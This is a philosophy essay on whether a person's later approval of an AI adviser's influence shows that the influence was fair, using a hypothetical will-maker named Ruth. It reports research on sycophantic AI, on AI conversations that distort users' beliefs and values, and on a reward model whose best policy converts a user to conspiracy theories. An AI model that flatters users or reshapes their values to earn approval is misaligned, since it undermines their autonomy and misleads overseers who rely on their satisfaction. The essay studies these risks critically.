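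How much the deliberator's approval is worth depends on when she gives it and what she knows at the time. She might give it before the conversations start (prior endorsement), when she looks back on them (retrospective endorsement), or after learning exactly how they influenced her (informed endorsement). Approving of the process also differs from approving of the result. The philosopher John Christman points out that someone might love being able to play the piano but hate the way he was taught.

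### Agreeing in advance

The advantage of prior endorsement is that the conversations haven't yet affected it. Suppose that on the first evening Ruth reads and signs a description of an adviser that tells only the truth, never hurries her and raises objections to its own arguments. All twelve routes fit that description, whichever verdict they lead to. She has therefore approved of *R* but not the choice of *r*, which is what needs vetting.

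A more detailed description could list the questions in order. But to judge whether the question about the sick child slants the discussion, Ruth would have to know what it leads people to think and whether they are right to think it. She would have to go through most of the deliberation to find that out, so she would no longer be approving it in advance.

Ruth is consenting to something that may change what she wants. That makes her case different from surgery, which people sensibly consent to without understanding it. A patient who wants to walk without pain still wants that after the operation, and she can soon tell whether it worked.

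Her prior endorsement can still exclude some kinds of influence. She might say at the start that she doesn't want the adviser to play on her fear of being forgotten. If it does so anyway, she has a valid complaint, even if she later feels grateful. This only works for influences she can think of beforehand, and the order of the questions would not have occurred to her.

### Ann, Beth and the dean

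When Ruth stood by her decision a month later, she was giving retrospective endorsement. In *Autonomous Agents* (1995), the philosopher Alfred Mele described a case in which such endorsement is sincere but seems worthless. Ann and Beth are equally talented philosophers. Ann works twelve hours every day and enjoys nearly all of it. Beth works less because, after years of careful thought, she values many other things above philosophy. Their dean wants Beth to be more like Ann, so he hires psychologists who work out what drives Ann and secretly brainwash Beth into having the same values. Beth is surprised by her new enthusiasm, but when she reflects on her priorities, she endorses them as fully as Ann endorses hers.

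Ann's devotion to philosophy seems to be her own, while Beth's seems to be the dean's doing. How the two women think now can't explain this difference, because the relevant parts of their minds match. Mele concludes that a person's history matters to whether she is autonomous, or self-governing. He holds a similar view, which he calls historicism or externalism, about moral responsibility.

Harry Frankfurt disagreed. In his theory, people have desires and also desires about which desires should move them to act, as when an addict craves a drug but wants not to give in. A person acts freely if she identifies with the desire that moves her, and it doesn't matter how she came to identify with it. Frankfurt accepted that this makes a person responsible for what she does even after someone has manipulated her into having an entirely new character. Circumstances beyond our control have shaped all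 of us, and he thought it irrelevant whether they were natural or part of somebody's plan.

Frankfurt has a point. If a fever had given Beth the same new values, few people would think she had to give them up, or that her colleagues could ignore what she now wanted. But Frankfurt was asking when people act freely and are responsible for what they do. Beth may be fully responsible for how she now spends her weekends, but we still can't judge from her approval whether the brainwashing was a good way to settle her values. If the dean had wanted a keen gardener, the psychologists could have copied a gardener's values into Beth, and she would have approved of that too.

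A supporter of the constitutive reading could follow Frankfurt in saying that Beth's new values have authority simply because she endorses them. But then the dean, like the brainwasher Carlsmith imagined, could give authority to any chosen values by getting Beth to endorse them. The test would no longer distinguish what Beth worked out for herself from what the dean wanted.

Ruth's case is less clear than Beth's. Mele objects that the psychologists bypassed Beth's capacity to control her own mental life, whereas Ruth's adviser gave her reasons and left her to assess them. Beth's case shows that sincere endorsement can follow illegitimate influence, but it doesn't show that Ruth's adviser influenced her illegitimately.

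### How much satisfaction is worth as evidence

On the evidential reading, Ruth's satisfaction counts in the adviser's favour only if people are satisfied more often after fair conversations than after slanted ones. Suppose that half of all advisers are slanted, and that 90% of people approve after a fair conversation and 60% after a slanted one. Then the probability that Ruth's adviser was fair, given that she approves, is

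0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.6

so her approval raises it from 50% to 60%. If people approve of slanted conversations just as often as fair ones, it stays at 50%. If 95% of them approve of slanted conversations, it falls to just under 49%, and her satisfaction becomes a very slight reason for suspicion.

The best evidence about which of these is closest to the truth comes from research on sycophancy, the tendency of AI systems to agree with people or flatter them too much. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined having behaved in a way that readers of an online forum had judged to be wrong, then read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum's readers. In the third, 800 participants discussed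 a quarrel from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o over eight turns. According to an earlier version of the paper (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the researchers told the model to treat the person's actions either as reasonable, justified and morally acceptable, or as unreasonable, unjustified and morally unacceptable.

The table gives the effect of the flattering version compared with the disapproving one, in points on a seven-point scale.

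| Outcome | First imagined quarrel | Second imagined quarrel | Own quarrel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in having been right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to apologise or make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the advice | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of returning for similar advice | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Participants also trusted the flattering version more. When they wrote to the other person in the quarrel, 50% of those given flattering advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the others.

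These experiments had no neutral adviser because, as Cheng and colleagues explain, people often took neutral replies as agreement. The results therefore don't measure how far flattery moved people from what they would otherwise have thought, and the disapproving model may have caused some of the movement. Nobody had established who was right in the participants' own quarrels, so the disapproving model must sometimes have been unfair.

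In the live conversations, the researchers fixed each model's verdict before the participant typed anything. This weakness in the design is informative about endorsement, because participants still rated both models well. Cheng and colleagues found that people described the flattering and disapproving versions as objective or fair about equally often. Participants rated the flattering version's quality about 9% higher, which implies that the disapproving one still scored around five out of seven.

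Ordinary models flatter people too. The researchers also tested 11 models available in 2025, which on average endorsed people's actions 49% more often than human advisers did. On 2,000 forum posts where readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong, the models sided with the poster 51% of the time. Newer models may behave differently.

### Satisfaction and regret in real conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for harmful influence in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude. The study defines a person as disempowered to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgements aren't authentically hers, or her actions conflict with her values. Transcripts rarely show what someone's values are, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment,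 using another version of Claude to rate it.

Severe potential to distort people's beliefs appeared in about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%). Severe potential to distort value judgements and severe potential to distort actions were each rarer, but both appeared in more than one in 10,000. Moderate or severe potential for at least one of the three appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software development. These figures are approximate. A model rated the conversations on a four-level scale, and its rating was within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, which is a fairly loose standard.

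Ruth's conversations might not have counted as distorting her value judgements. The lowest rating for such distortion applies to an AI system that helps someone clarify her own values and offers several perspectives without imposing a judgement. Her adviser did roughly that, while also choosing which perspectives to offer and in what order.

The researchers then examined a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of distortion received a thumbs up more often than average. Ratings were also above average when there were signs that a user had actually adopted a false belief. But when there were signs that a user had acted against her values or made a value judgement that wasn't her own, ratings were well below average, often because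 she had expressed regret.

The December conversations suggest that people are more likely to feel regret when they see evidence that something went wrong. Signs of distorted action appeared in 0.018% of the conversations, or roughly 270. Typically, someone had sent a partner or relative a message drafted by Claude, and it had gone badly. Sharma and colleagues paraphrase these people's reactions with phrases like "it wasn't me". Signs of distorted belief appeared in 0.048%, or about 720 conversations, and most of these people still held the belief. A partner may reply angrily to a strange message within the hour, but someone who has come to believe that her neighbours are spying on her may not find any proof she would accept that they aren't.

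These results count against the strongest version of premise 4, which says that the deliberator's endorsement cannot vet the choice of route. People sometimes notice that an AI system has led them astray, and their regret is good evidence that something went wrong. The absence of regret is much weaker evidence that nothing did. In the December sample, the researchers found no cases in which Claude had distorted someone's value judgements. But they could find a case only if the person recognised the distortion and mentioned it in the same conversation, so the count could be zero even if people's values often changed without their noticing.

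The ratings are also limited evidence, because each covered a whole conversation and the people who leave ratings may not be typical. Training on people's preferences may not make the problem worse, either. Sharma and colleagues used a model that Anthropic had trained to predict which answers are preferable to choose among possible replies to 360 invented prompts, and its choices did not much change the share of disempowering replies. Still, if slanted conversations please people at least as much as fair ones, Ruth's satisfaction is weak evidence that hers were fair.

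### A process she watched and liked

In 1991, Christman proposed judging a desire by how it developed. *Assessing "non-alienation" in John Christman's conception of personal autonomy* (Quante, 2012) explains that he started from Frankfurt's theory and a similar one by Gerald Dworkin, and added a historical component. Under his conditions, which Mele quotes in *History and Personal Autonomy* (1993), a person is autonomous with respect to a desire if she paid attention to how it developed and did not resist that development, or would not have resisted it if she had paid attention. Her lack of resistance must not be due to anything that inhibits self-reflection, and her reflection must be at least minimally rational and free of self-deception.

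Beth fails these conditions, as she should, because she would have resisted if she had seen what the psychologists were doing. Ruth seems to pass. She saw every step, since each one was a question addressed to her, and she liked them all. The adviser encouraged her to reflect, and she did so sensibly. But she would also have passed if the adviser had started with its other question and she had ended at "not much".

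That may be acceptable in a theory of autonomy. Two people can autonomously reach opposite conclusions, so perhaps one person could do so in two possible versions of her life. But if she would pass the test whichever route the adviser chose, passing can't show that her verdict didn't depend on that choice.

Christman's conditions could be read more strictly. It seems better to say that Ruth didn't attend to the whole process, because she attended to the questions the adviser asked but not to how it chose them. We then have to ask whether she would have resisted had she known about the choice. We might instead say that the order of the questions inhibited her self-reflection by exploiting her bias towards her current leaning. But any order would have done that, and hardly anyone could then be autonomous about a view formed by hearing one thing after another.

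Christman acknowledges that hypothetical questions like this are troublesome because accidental features of the imagined situation could affect the answer. His *Autonomy, Self Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy* also discusses the problem that tests based on reflection seem to require more self-knowledge than most people can achieve. In his later work, a person must not feel alienated from a desire when she reflects on its history under a variety of conditions. Varying the conditions helps because a view she would keep in different moods and different company is less likely to depend on any one conversation. However, this comes close to requiring the same response under every condition, and someone still has to decide which conditions to include.

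### Learning how the influence worked

Suppose the adviser's maker shows Ruth its records, and she learns that nine of the twelve routes lead people like her to the large bequest. She also learns that the adviser started with the sick child because earlier users gave high ratings to conversations that began that way. If she still approves, her endorsement is worth more than the satisfaction she expressed to her friend, because any influence that depended on her not knowing these facts should have worn off. Disclosure followed by a rebuttal undid the model's influence in the conspiracy experiments.

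Knowing about an influence doesn't always remove it, though. Cheng and colleagues told some participants in an experiment with imagined quarrels that the reply came from a person, and others that it came from an AI system. The second group trusted the reply less and rated it lower, but the researchers found no sign that flattery affected their judgement any less. Learning that an AI system wrote something reveals much less than Ruth's records would. The participants who discussed their own quarrels learned only after the final survey that the researchers had decided the model's stance in advance, so that experiment can't show whether knowing this would have changed their minds.

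It is also unclear which version of a person should judge the change. If Beth learns what the dean did, she may be furious and go back to her old life. But if she really has Ann's values, she may conclude that the dean behaved disgracefully and that she was lucky he did. We could ask what Beth would have said before the brainwashing, but she would have judged the new life by her old values. By the same test, Ruth on the first evening might reject a change of mind that she was right to make.

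Reading the records is itself a deliberation, and it has its own route. "The adviser began with the question that people found most helpful" and "the adviser began with the question that led most people to give their money away" could both be true of the same question, but they might leave Ruth with quite different opinions of it. In the notation, her informed endorsement is

*V*′ = *D*(*p*′, *E*′, *r*′)

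where *p*′ is Ruth as the three weeks left her, *E*′ includes the facts about how the adviser influenced her, and *r*′ is the way someone explains those facts. If we use *V*′ to vet the original route, we need some reason to trust *r*′. Asking Ruth whether she endorses *r*′ only raises the same question again, much as in the circle that Carlsmith described. The chain could stop if every possible Ruth would approve, but she has no direct way to find out.

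### What an AI guide adds to an old regress

The same regress arises without AI. Ruth's ways of thinking came from her parents, her school and her years in business, and she has nothing else to use when she examines them. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy, ethical*, autonomy requires that a person be able to assess her values critically, not that she be their ultimate source. If the regress discredits Ruth's endorsement of her adviser, it seems also to discredit her endorsement of her upbringing, and everyone else's endorsement of theirs. That would leave nobody with values of her own, so the argument is probably mistaken.

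This is a good reply to anyone who demands a guarantee that depends on no further assumptions, because people have never had one. In ordinary life, they have had many occasions for second thoughts, most of them unconnected. Ruth might reconsider her will after an argument with her sister, while reading a novel, or at a funeral. Suppose each occasion has a 40% chance of revealing a slant in her thinking. If the three are independent, the chance that she misses it all three times is 0.6³, or about 22%. If the same adviser guides her thoughts on each occasion, and missing the slant once means missing it every time, the chance that she never notices it is 60%.

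A woman who grew up in a sect to which her teachers, friends and doctor all belonged may sincerely endorse her upbringing, but most of us would give her endorsement less weight than that of someone who had also lived elsewhere. This suggests that we already treat endorsement as stronger evidence when it has survived several independent challenges. An AI adviser could put Ruth in a similar position without anyone cutting her off from other people, because it is the easiest thing to consult about the will, the novel, and whether her sister had a point.

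A deliberator's endorsement is weaker evidence of a sound process when the adviser was trained on people's approval. A sect also wants its members to be content, but it can't adjust every sentence to what has pleased thousands of earlier listeners. When developers train an adviser on people's ratings, they tend to remove the ways of talking that people complain about, so the slanted ones that remain are mostly ones people like. Ruth's lack of complaint is then partly a product of the training, and we learn little from it that we couldn't have predicted before she sat down.

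This matters more when more of her thinking goes through the adviser. If she uses it only for the will and still argues with her friend and her grandson, she keeps most of her other chances to notice a slant. She loses many of those chances if she practises the arguments with the adviser beforehand and asks it afterwards who was right.

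## Epistemic dependence on the system that advises

Ruth had to take someone else's word to settle her will, because she can't forecast the population of 2300 or test groundwater herself. Without the adviser, she would have had to believe a demographer and an engineer. Philosophers use the term "epistemic dependence" for relying on another's word for claims one cannot check. Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, argued that it is often rational.

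Hardwig believed that smoking causes lung cancer and that relativity physics is correct, but he had no evidence of his own for either. He could perhaps have gathered the evidence for any one of his beliefs, but not for all of them. Having struggled with first-year calculus, he doubted that he could ever do it for relativity. He held that if B has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons for a claim, then B has good reasons to believe it too, even if only A has done the research and B couldn't follow it. Someone who insisted on working everything out alone would end up with crude and untested beliefs. Matheson (2022) describes the same tension in *Why Think for Yourself?*: taking a question seriously seems to require using the best available route to the answer, which typically isn't thinking for yourself.

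Hardwig also claimed that a person's reasons for trusting an expert are evidence only that the expert knows what he is talking about, not evidence for the expert's claim. Almassi, in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, rejects this "no-evidence thesis" but agrees that experts' dependence on one another is important. Either way, the person needs some way to tell who the experts are, and Hardwig accepted that rational deference is impossible without one.

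### Choosing an expert without being one

In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asked how a novice can choose between two experts who disagree. He listed five kinds of evidence: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals of their expertise (including formal credentials), signs of interest or bias, and track records. Suppose Ruth's AI adviser has told her that a charity that seals waste sites will still be solvent in five years, and has led her to think that distance in time makes no moral difference. She then consults a rival AI adviser, which disputes both claims.

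The arguments about the charity may not help her much, because they rest on premises about investment returns and legal liabilities that she can't assess. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* calls it extremely unpromising for a novice to try to settle such an issue herself. Goldman suggests that she could instead watch how the debate goes. If one side answers every objection and the other leaves several unanswered, that is some evidence that the first side has more expertise. Speed and polish are weaker evidence, because a well-coached witness has them too, and they are weaker still with AI advisers, which can answer almost any objection fluently within seconds. Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026), in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems*, point out that such systems can express confidence and warmth whether or not they are competent, and that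 their explanations can omit factors that influenced the answer.

Ruth can assess the arguments about distance in time more easily. She understands as well as anyone the claim that a child's illness is equally bad in any century, so she can judge the argument directly. But she already spent three weeks doing that, and her conclusion may have depended on the route her deliberation took.

Counting the experts on each side seems safer. Goldman used Bayes's rule to show when it works. Let *H* be the disputed claim, *X* the fact that one model supports it, and *Y* the fact that another does. Learning both multiplies the odds of *H* by

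[P(*X* | *H*) / P(*X* | not *H*)] × [P(*Y* | *X*, *H*) / P(*Y* | *X*, not *H*)]

The second bracket measures how much evidence the other model's agreement adds. If that model is equally likely to agree with the first whether the claim is true or false, the bracket equals 1 and the agreement adds no evidence. Goldman's extreme case is a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that Ruth starts out 50% confident in a claim and that a model supports 80% of true claims and 40% of false ones.

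| What Ruth learns | Probability that the claim is true |
|---|---|
| One model supports it | 67% |
| Two independent models support it | 80% |
| Two support it, but the second agrees with the first 90% of the time, whether the claim is true or false | 67% |
| Ten support it, and each after the first agrees with the earlier ones 95% of the time if the claim is true and 90% if it is false | 76% |

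Agreement among ten models that mostly share their mistakes is weaker evidence than agreement between two that don't. Models can share mistakes without copying one another if they all reflect the same third source, as models trained on much of the same text easily could. The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that a novice may assume experts are independent until she has evidence that they aren't. Goldman replied that people who work in one field are very often influenced by the same third party. His reply applies at least as strongly to models with shared training data. Agreement is stronger evidence if one model has examined separate evidence, or has tried to rebut the other's reasons and failed.

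Agreement among models is evidence for a moral claim only if models are more likely to agree on it when it is true. Goldman noted that scientists' agreement would never be evidence if they formed their beliefs purely by negotiating with one another, with no influence from nature. Models get their moral views from what people have written and from what developers and raters have rewarded, so Ruth has to assume that those people were responding to moral truth. That is plausible for the wrongness of torturing animals for fun, but less so for what we owe people who don't yet exist, which the writers themselves disagree about.

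Goldman treats credentials as another form of agreement, since examiners pass students who share their methods and accept what they regard as the basic facts. An AI system's test scores work similarly. Examiners can get the right answers to a test on company accounts from the accounts themselves, but a high score on a test of moral judgement shows that the system agrees with whoever wrote the answers.

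Evidence of bias is often the easiest kind for a novice to obtain. Goldman cites a 1999 comparison of studies of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of those funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. Ruth could find out whether her adviser's owner takes money from the charities it recommends. If it does, she has reason to trust the adviser less on both questions. If it doesn't, the adviser may still have become biased in training, and the rival may have the same bias. Goldman considered a bias shared by a whole field more serious than a financial interest, because it is harder for a novice to detect.

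He thought that track records might be the best evidence. A novice who can't mark an expert's answers today can still use them, because a question that only experts can answer now may be one that anybody can answer later. In 2000, only an astronomer could say whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to tell. Ruth could ask her adviser for twenty yes-or-no forecasts about charities' accounts and wait a year. If it got eighteen right, she could reasonably trust it about the charity's next five years, since someone guessing would do that well only about once in 5,000 attempts. She should trust it less about the year 2300, because nobody alive will see how those forecasts turn out.

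No future observation will show whether distance in time matters morally, and skill with accounts is not evidence of good moral judgement. On the moral question, Ruth can rely only on what she can learn about the owner's interests and on her own assessment of the arguments.

### Cognitive islands

In *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, Nguyen studies subjects in which only someone who already has the skill can recognise who else has it. A subject is a cognitive island if it has no test whose result an outsider can read and no link to another subject that has such a test. Axe-throwing is not an island, because anyone can see whether the axe hit the target. Particle physics may have no such test of its own, but nuclear engineers rely on it, and anyone can see whether a reactor works.

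The philosopher Michael Cholbi argued on similar grounds that moral experts are of no use, because novices can't identify them and experts don't need them. Nguyen replies that most people are neither novices nor perfect experts. Someone may rely on a friend who usually reaches the same moral conclusions but gets there faster, or on one who has proved sensible on other matters and doesn't share her blind spot about race. She can even find that a friend is a better judge than she is, if the friend keeps producing arguments that she comes to see are better than hers, explains her own intuitions more clearly than she can, or notices details that she missed.

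Ruth's adviser passes all these tests. It put her half-formed thoughts into clear sentences and raised considerations she had never thought of. But it could have done the same while leading her to "not much". The conspiracy experiments showed that a model can argue about equally well for and against the same claim. A human friend who can explain a moral view well has probably spent time thinking about it. But if a model can explain almost any view well, a good explanation from it gives Ruth little reason to prefer that view.

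Nguyen considers morality one of the most likely islands but does not argue the case at length. Moral advice has visible results, but it takes moral judgement to tell whether they are good. If a friend tells Ruth to apologise to her sister and the two are reconciled, the advice seems to have worked only if Ruth already thinks the reconciliation was worth the apology. Law and medicine also depend on moral judgements, but their practical success may not reveal bad ones. A hospital that rations treatment on a bad principle can still run smoothly, whereas a reactor built on bad physics will not. Ruth could expose some bad advisers by testing them for contradictions, but a consistent fanatic would pass. These considerations suggest that morality is at least close to being an island, although many facts relevant to moral decisions can be checked. Ruth can check whether her charity is solvent, for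 example, but has no similar way to check how much distance in time matters.

On an island, errors can reinforce themselves. Suppose Ruth chooses between two advisers by asking each 100 yes-or-no moral questions and counting how often they agree with her. One adviser is right 90% of the time and the other 30%, and everyone's mistakes are independent. If Ruth is right 80% of the time, she will agree with the more accurate adviser on about 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of the questions.

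| Ruth's own accuracy | Agreement with the good adviser | Agreement with the bad adviser |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 74% | 38% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 30% | 34% | 58% |

If her judgement is mostly sound, she picks the good adviser and can learn from it, but if it is mostly unsound, she picks the bad one, which confirms her mistakes and makes her surer of them. Nguyen calls this a runaway echo chamber. She can fall into it while conscientiously checking her opinions against those of the best judge she can find. A check that didn't depend on her moral judgement would stop the process, but no such check exists on an island. People who disagree about morality can't settle the matter with a panel of experts either, because they will disagree about whom to appoint. Nguyen takes this point from Sarah McGrath, who observed that there is no moral equivalent of an eye test.

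An adviser that adapts to its client makes things worse, even for someone with sound judgement. If it works out what Ruth thinks and agrees every time, it scores 100%, compared with 74% for the good adviser. Nguyen considers whether people should stop selecting whom to listen to and listen to everyone equally. In the computer models he describes, this improved beliefs only if more confident people were more likely to be right. That assumption was already implausible for people, and AI systems can sound confident about anything.

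### Being told and understanding

Suppose that the adviser is right about distance in time, and that Ruth simply believes it. Hills (2013), in *Moral Testimony*, explains why she might still lack moral understanding. If you are wondering whether to eat meat, it is normal to ask a friend whether animals can suffer and believe her answer. It seems odder to ask her whether eating meat is wrong and simply accept that it is. Hills calls a moral claim given without reasons "pure moral testimony", which may pass on knowledge but does not usually pass on moral understanding.

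She defines understanding by six abilities. Let *p* be a moral truth and *q* the reason it is true. Someone who understands why *p* can follow another person's explanation of it and explain it in her own words. She can conclude *p* from *q* and, given *p*, supply *q*. She can also do both for a similar truth with a similar reason. For instance, if Ruth understands why distance in time doesn't matter, she should be able to work out what follows about a sick child on another continent. These abilities take practice.

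On this view, understanding matters partly because it helps a person judge new cases and partly because it affects the moral worth of what she does. According to Hills, a shopkeeper who gives the correct change only because someone told him it was right does the right thing, but not for the reasons that make it right. *Becoming One’s Own Moral Compass* quotes her earlier remark that a virtuous person is "her own moral compass" and does not merely have access to one.

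Julia Markovits disagrees about moral worth. A patient who takes a medicine because a doctor recommends it seems to be acting for a good reason, so someone who follows reliable moral advice may be too. *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* argues that the abilities Hills describes are too narrow to account for what people learn about morality from their own experience. *Testimony and Moral Understanding* (2013) grants that testimony yields only knowledge, but denies that we would do better to disregard reliable testimony. Hills accepts that people whose judgement is poor may do better to believe what others tell them. She discusses Karen Jones's example of Peter, who is committed to avoiding sexism but recognises only blatant cases.

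Ruth's adviser mostly gave her reasons. *Moral testimony* (Hills, 2019) distinguishes transmission, in which a person learns something second-hand by being told it, from propagation, which leads to first-hand knowledge. Ruth's three weeks look more like propagation. She can explain her view and apply it to the child on another continent, so the worry about pure testimony is hardly relevant to her.

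But on Hills's definition, nobody can understand why something is true unless it is true. If the adviser had led Ruth to conclude that she owes future people "not much", she could have explained that view and applied it to new cases just as well. At most one of the two views is true, so she can't tell from her own fluency whether she understands what she owes them. She no longer relies on the adviser's word for the conclusion, but she still relies on its choice of which reasons she practises.

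### Losing the ability to judge alone

Frequent reliance might also weaken a person's unaided judgement. Mirsky and colleagues warn that success at a task can hide misconceptions and excessive dependence, so researchers need to measure whether people's knowledge and skills last once the assistance stops. They cite longitudinal evidence that people who chose to use a chatbot more also became more dependent. This evidence does not establish that the conditions researchers assigned people to caused the dependence, and people already inclined to lean on others may simply have used the chatbot more.

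Ideally, people would rely on a system only as far as its competence justified. The experiments on quarrels suggest that they often don't, because participants trusted the flattering adviser more.

Loss of skill is comparatively easy to measure in medicine. A hospital could switch off a program that marks tumours on scans and use later biopsies to count how many tumours its radiologists missed. To measure a loss of writing skill, a teacher could compare essays that students wrote without help before and after a year of using an assistant. A clear decline in either case would be some reason, though not a strong one, to worry that people might also get worse at reflecting on their values, which also seems to improve with practice. A radiologist uses a narrow skill dozens of times a day, whereas Ruth may make two wills in her life and gets most of her moral practice from her family and neighbours,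 with or without an adviser. The co-writing experiments don't show whether reflection declines, because they measured what people thought and not how well they could think without the assistant.

Loss of moral skill would also be harder to detect. An examiner could see whether Ruth was still able to explain her views, but couldn't mark her conclusions about new cases without already knowing the right answers. The loss would also harm her more than a loss of skill harms the radiologist, who can still choose a scanning program by its record. If morality is a cognitive island, Ruth relies mainly on her own moral judgement to choose whom to trust, and she would need that same judgement to notice that she had chosen badly.

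### If the adviser is in fact reliable

A defender of AI advice might accept all this but deny that it harms Ruth. According to reliabilism, a theory in the philosophy of knowledge, a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs, whether or not the believer can show that it does. A small child knows that an animal is a cow because her mother told her, even though she couldn't defend her mother's reliability. Similarly, if Ruth's adviser leads people to sound verdicts 90% of the time, compared with 80% on their own, she does better by relying on it, even if she can't prove how reliable it is.

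The reliabilist can add that demanding proof would rule out far too much. Hardwig pointed out that a patient can check on a cardiologist only by asking other doctors, and then he depends on them too. Goldman describes an even more trusting view, held by Tyler Burge and Richard Foley, on which someone's asserting a claim gives a hearer some reason to believe it, unless she has stronger reasons not to. Someone who rejected a reliable adviser for lack of proof would end up with worse beliefs and gain only independence.

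This seems right about the quality of Ruth's verdict, but it doesn't settle what anyone may conclude from her having passed the test. Suppose that half the public uses an adviser that leads to sound verdicts 90% of the time, the other half uses one that does so only 40% of the time, and nobody can tell them apart. Ruth has the better one. Her executor knows only that she used one of the two and passed the test, so he should put the chance that her verdict is sound at 65%, even though her adviser's actual success rate is 90%. Better information about the adviser would raise his estimate without improving her verdict.

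A person can also lose the default right to trust others because of something they learn. In one of Goldman's examples, a man resting in a parked car with his eyes shut hears someone describe the passing traffic. He is entitled to believe the descriptions until he opens his eyes and sees that the speaker is wearing a blindfold. The evidence that training on approval can bias an adviser is much less decisive than the blindfold, but it gives Ruth some reason to want more than the default right to trust.

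Premise 5 of the argument against the test is that other people cannot vet the adviser's choice of route without relying on similar systems. This is a claim about what people are entitled to conclude, so it could be true even if the adviser were excellent and everyone it advised reached a sound verdict. The reliabilist reply refutes only the stronger claim that depending on an AI system makes a verdict worse.

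The reliabilist might then apply the theory to the vetting and say that, if Ruth's friend checks the adviser with another AI system that is in fact reliable, the friend has perhaps vetted the adviser after all. But the checker has to be reliable at catching this adviser's mistakes. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 conversations are slanted. The checker passes all 900 fair ones and, because it was trained on the same text as the adviser, 90 of the slanted ones as well. It is right 91% of the time, but 90 of the 990 conversations it passes are slanted, so its approval reduces the chance of a slant only from 10% to 9.1%. Premise 5 therefore supports the argument only where the systems share their errors.

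It is also too strong if applied to everything in Ruth's deliberation. Her friend can compare the adviser's old forecasts with the charities' published accounts without AI help. A sensible friend can also judge the simpler moral arguments for herself. Nguyen adds that if a person's friends are perceptive and would speak up, even their silence is some evidence that she hasn't gone badly wrong. Their silence is much weaker evidence if they asked the same adviser what to think of her will.

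Rivelli (2025), in *AIMED*, rejects any reliabilist defence of AI in ethics. Rivelli argues that AI systems may help people discover options, but that their output cannot help justify a choice, partly because no machine can derive what ought to be done from data about the world unless a person supplies a moral premise. Even if that is so, the output could still be evidence, just as a thermometer's readings are evidence of the temperature although people had to choose its scale.

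Rivelli's practical proposal is more persuasive. A committee of people who did not take part in the work with the AI system would debate its proposals without it and have to defend their choice with an argument that stands on its own. If the committee fully understood a proposal, the debate would be the kind of vetting that is impossible according to premise 5. The members could amend the proposals or send them back, but they would still need to think of the options that the proposals left out.

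All of this assumes that there is a fact for the adviser to be reliable about, as there is on the evidential reading. On the constitutive reading, there is no fact for Ruth's verdict to match until she reaches it. An adviser that kept within the test's conditions and always led its clients to conclusions they endorsed would then have a perfect record, even if it had steered every client to the large bequest.

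## The loss of an independent reference point

To notice that an adviser steers its clients, someone would have to compare the clients' verdicts with something the adviser hadn't influenced. Ruth still has the will she drafted ten years ago, before she used any AI system. It records her values from before the conversations, so she can use it as an independent reference point to check her verdict. The old will leaves nearly everything to her family, and the new one leaves most of it to projects for people not yet born. Her view has changed a great deal, but she can't tell from the comparison whether she was right to change it.

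So Ruth also needs to know which version of herself should judge the change. Researchers have studied this question in simple mathematical models, where they can list the possible answers and work out what an AI system would do under each.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

AI researchers often describe a task as a series of steps. At each step the system takes an action and receives a score, and the best policy is the one with the highest expected total. The scoring rule represents what a person wants, and it normally stays the same. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) lets it change. In the paper's dynamic-reward model, the person has a cognitive state, θ, which covers anything that affects how she evaluates the system's actions, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's actions can alter θ. The function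 *u*(θ, *a*) gives the score that a person in state θ assigns to action *a*. A person in one state can also score what happens to her in another, as when someone sober judges what she does when drunk.

In their main example, a system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. At first, he scores being left alone at +10 and being shown conspiracy theories at −100. But seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores them at +100 and their absence at −100. If the system stops showing them, he returns to his old outlook.

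Suppose the system maximises the total of Bob's scores as he feels them at the time, roughly as a recommender system trained on clicks does.

| Number of steps | Total if it always leaves Bob alone | Total if it always shows him conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

If the system plans more than two steps ahead, its best policy is to convert Bob to conspiracy theories at once and keep him converted. Its objective contains an influence incentive, meaning that changing Bob's values is part of the best strategy for scoring well, even though nobody gave the system a preference for those theories.

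A stronger objection from Bob would only delay this. If he scored his first exposure at −10,000, converting him would still produce a higher total score after 113 steps, which he might scroll through in an afternoon. Carroll and colleagues prove a general result for cases where a person has two possible outlooks and can't return to the first. If the second yields a higher long-run average score, a system that plans far enough ahead will bring it about.

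Making the system plan only one step ahead would protect Bob but not everyone. Clickbait earns a high score immediately but then leaves the reader disillusioned with everything else the system recommends, and only a system that plans further ahead would account for that harm.

The rise in Bob's scores supports the system only if the −100 and the +100 are on a common scale, but they come from two outlooks that agree about very little. If the original Bob learned how the system used his answers, he might report his objection as −1,000,000, and the converted Bob could respond with a score above +1,000,000.

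### Which Bob should judge

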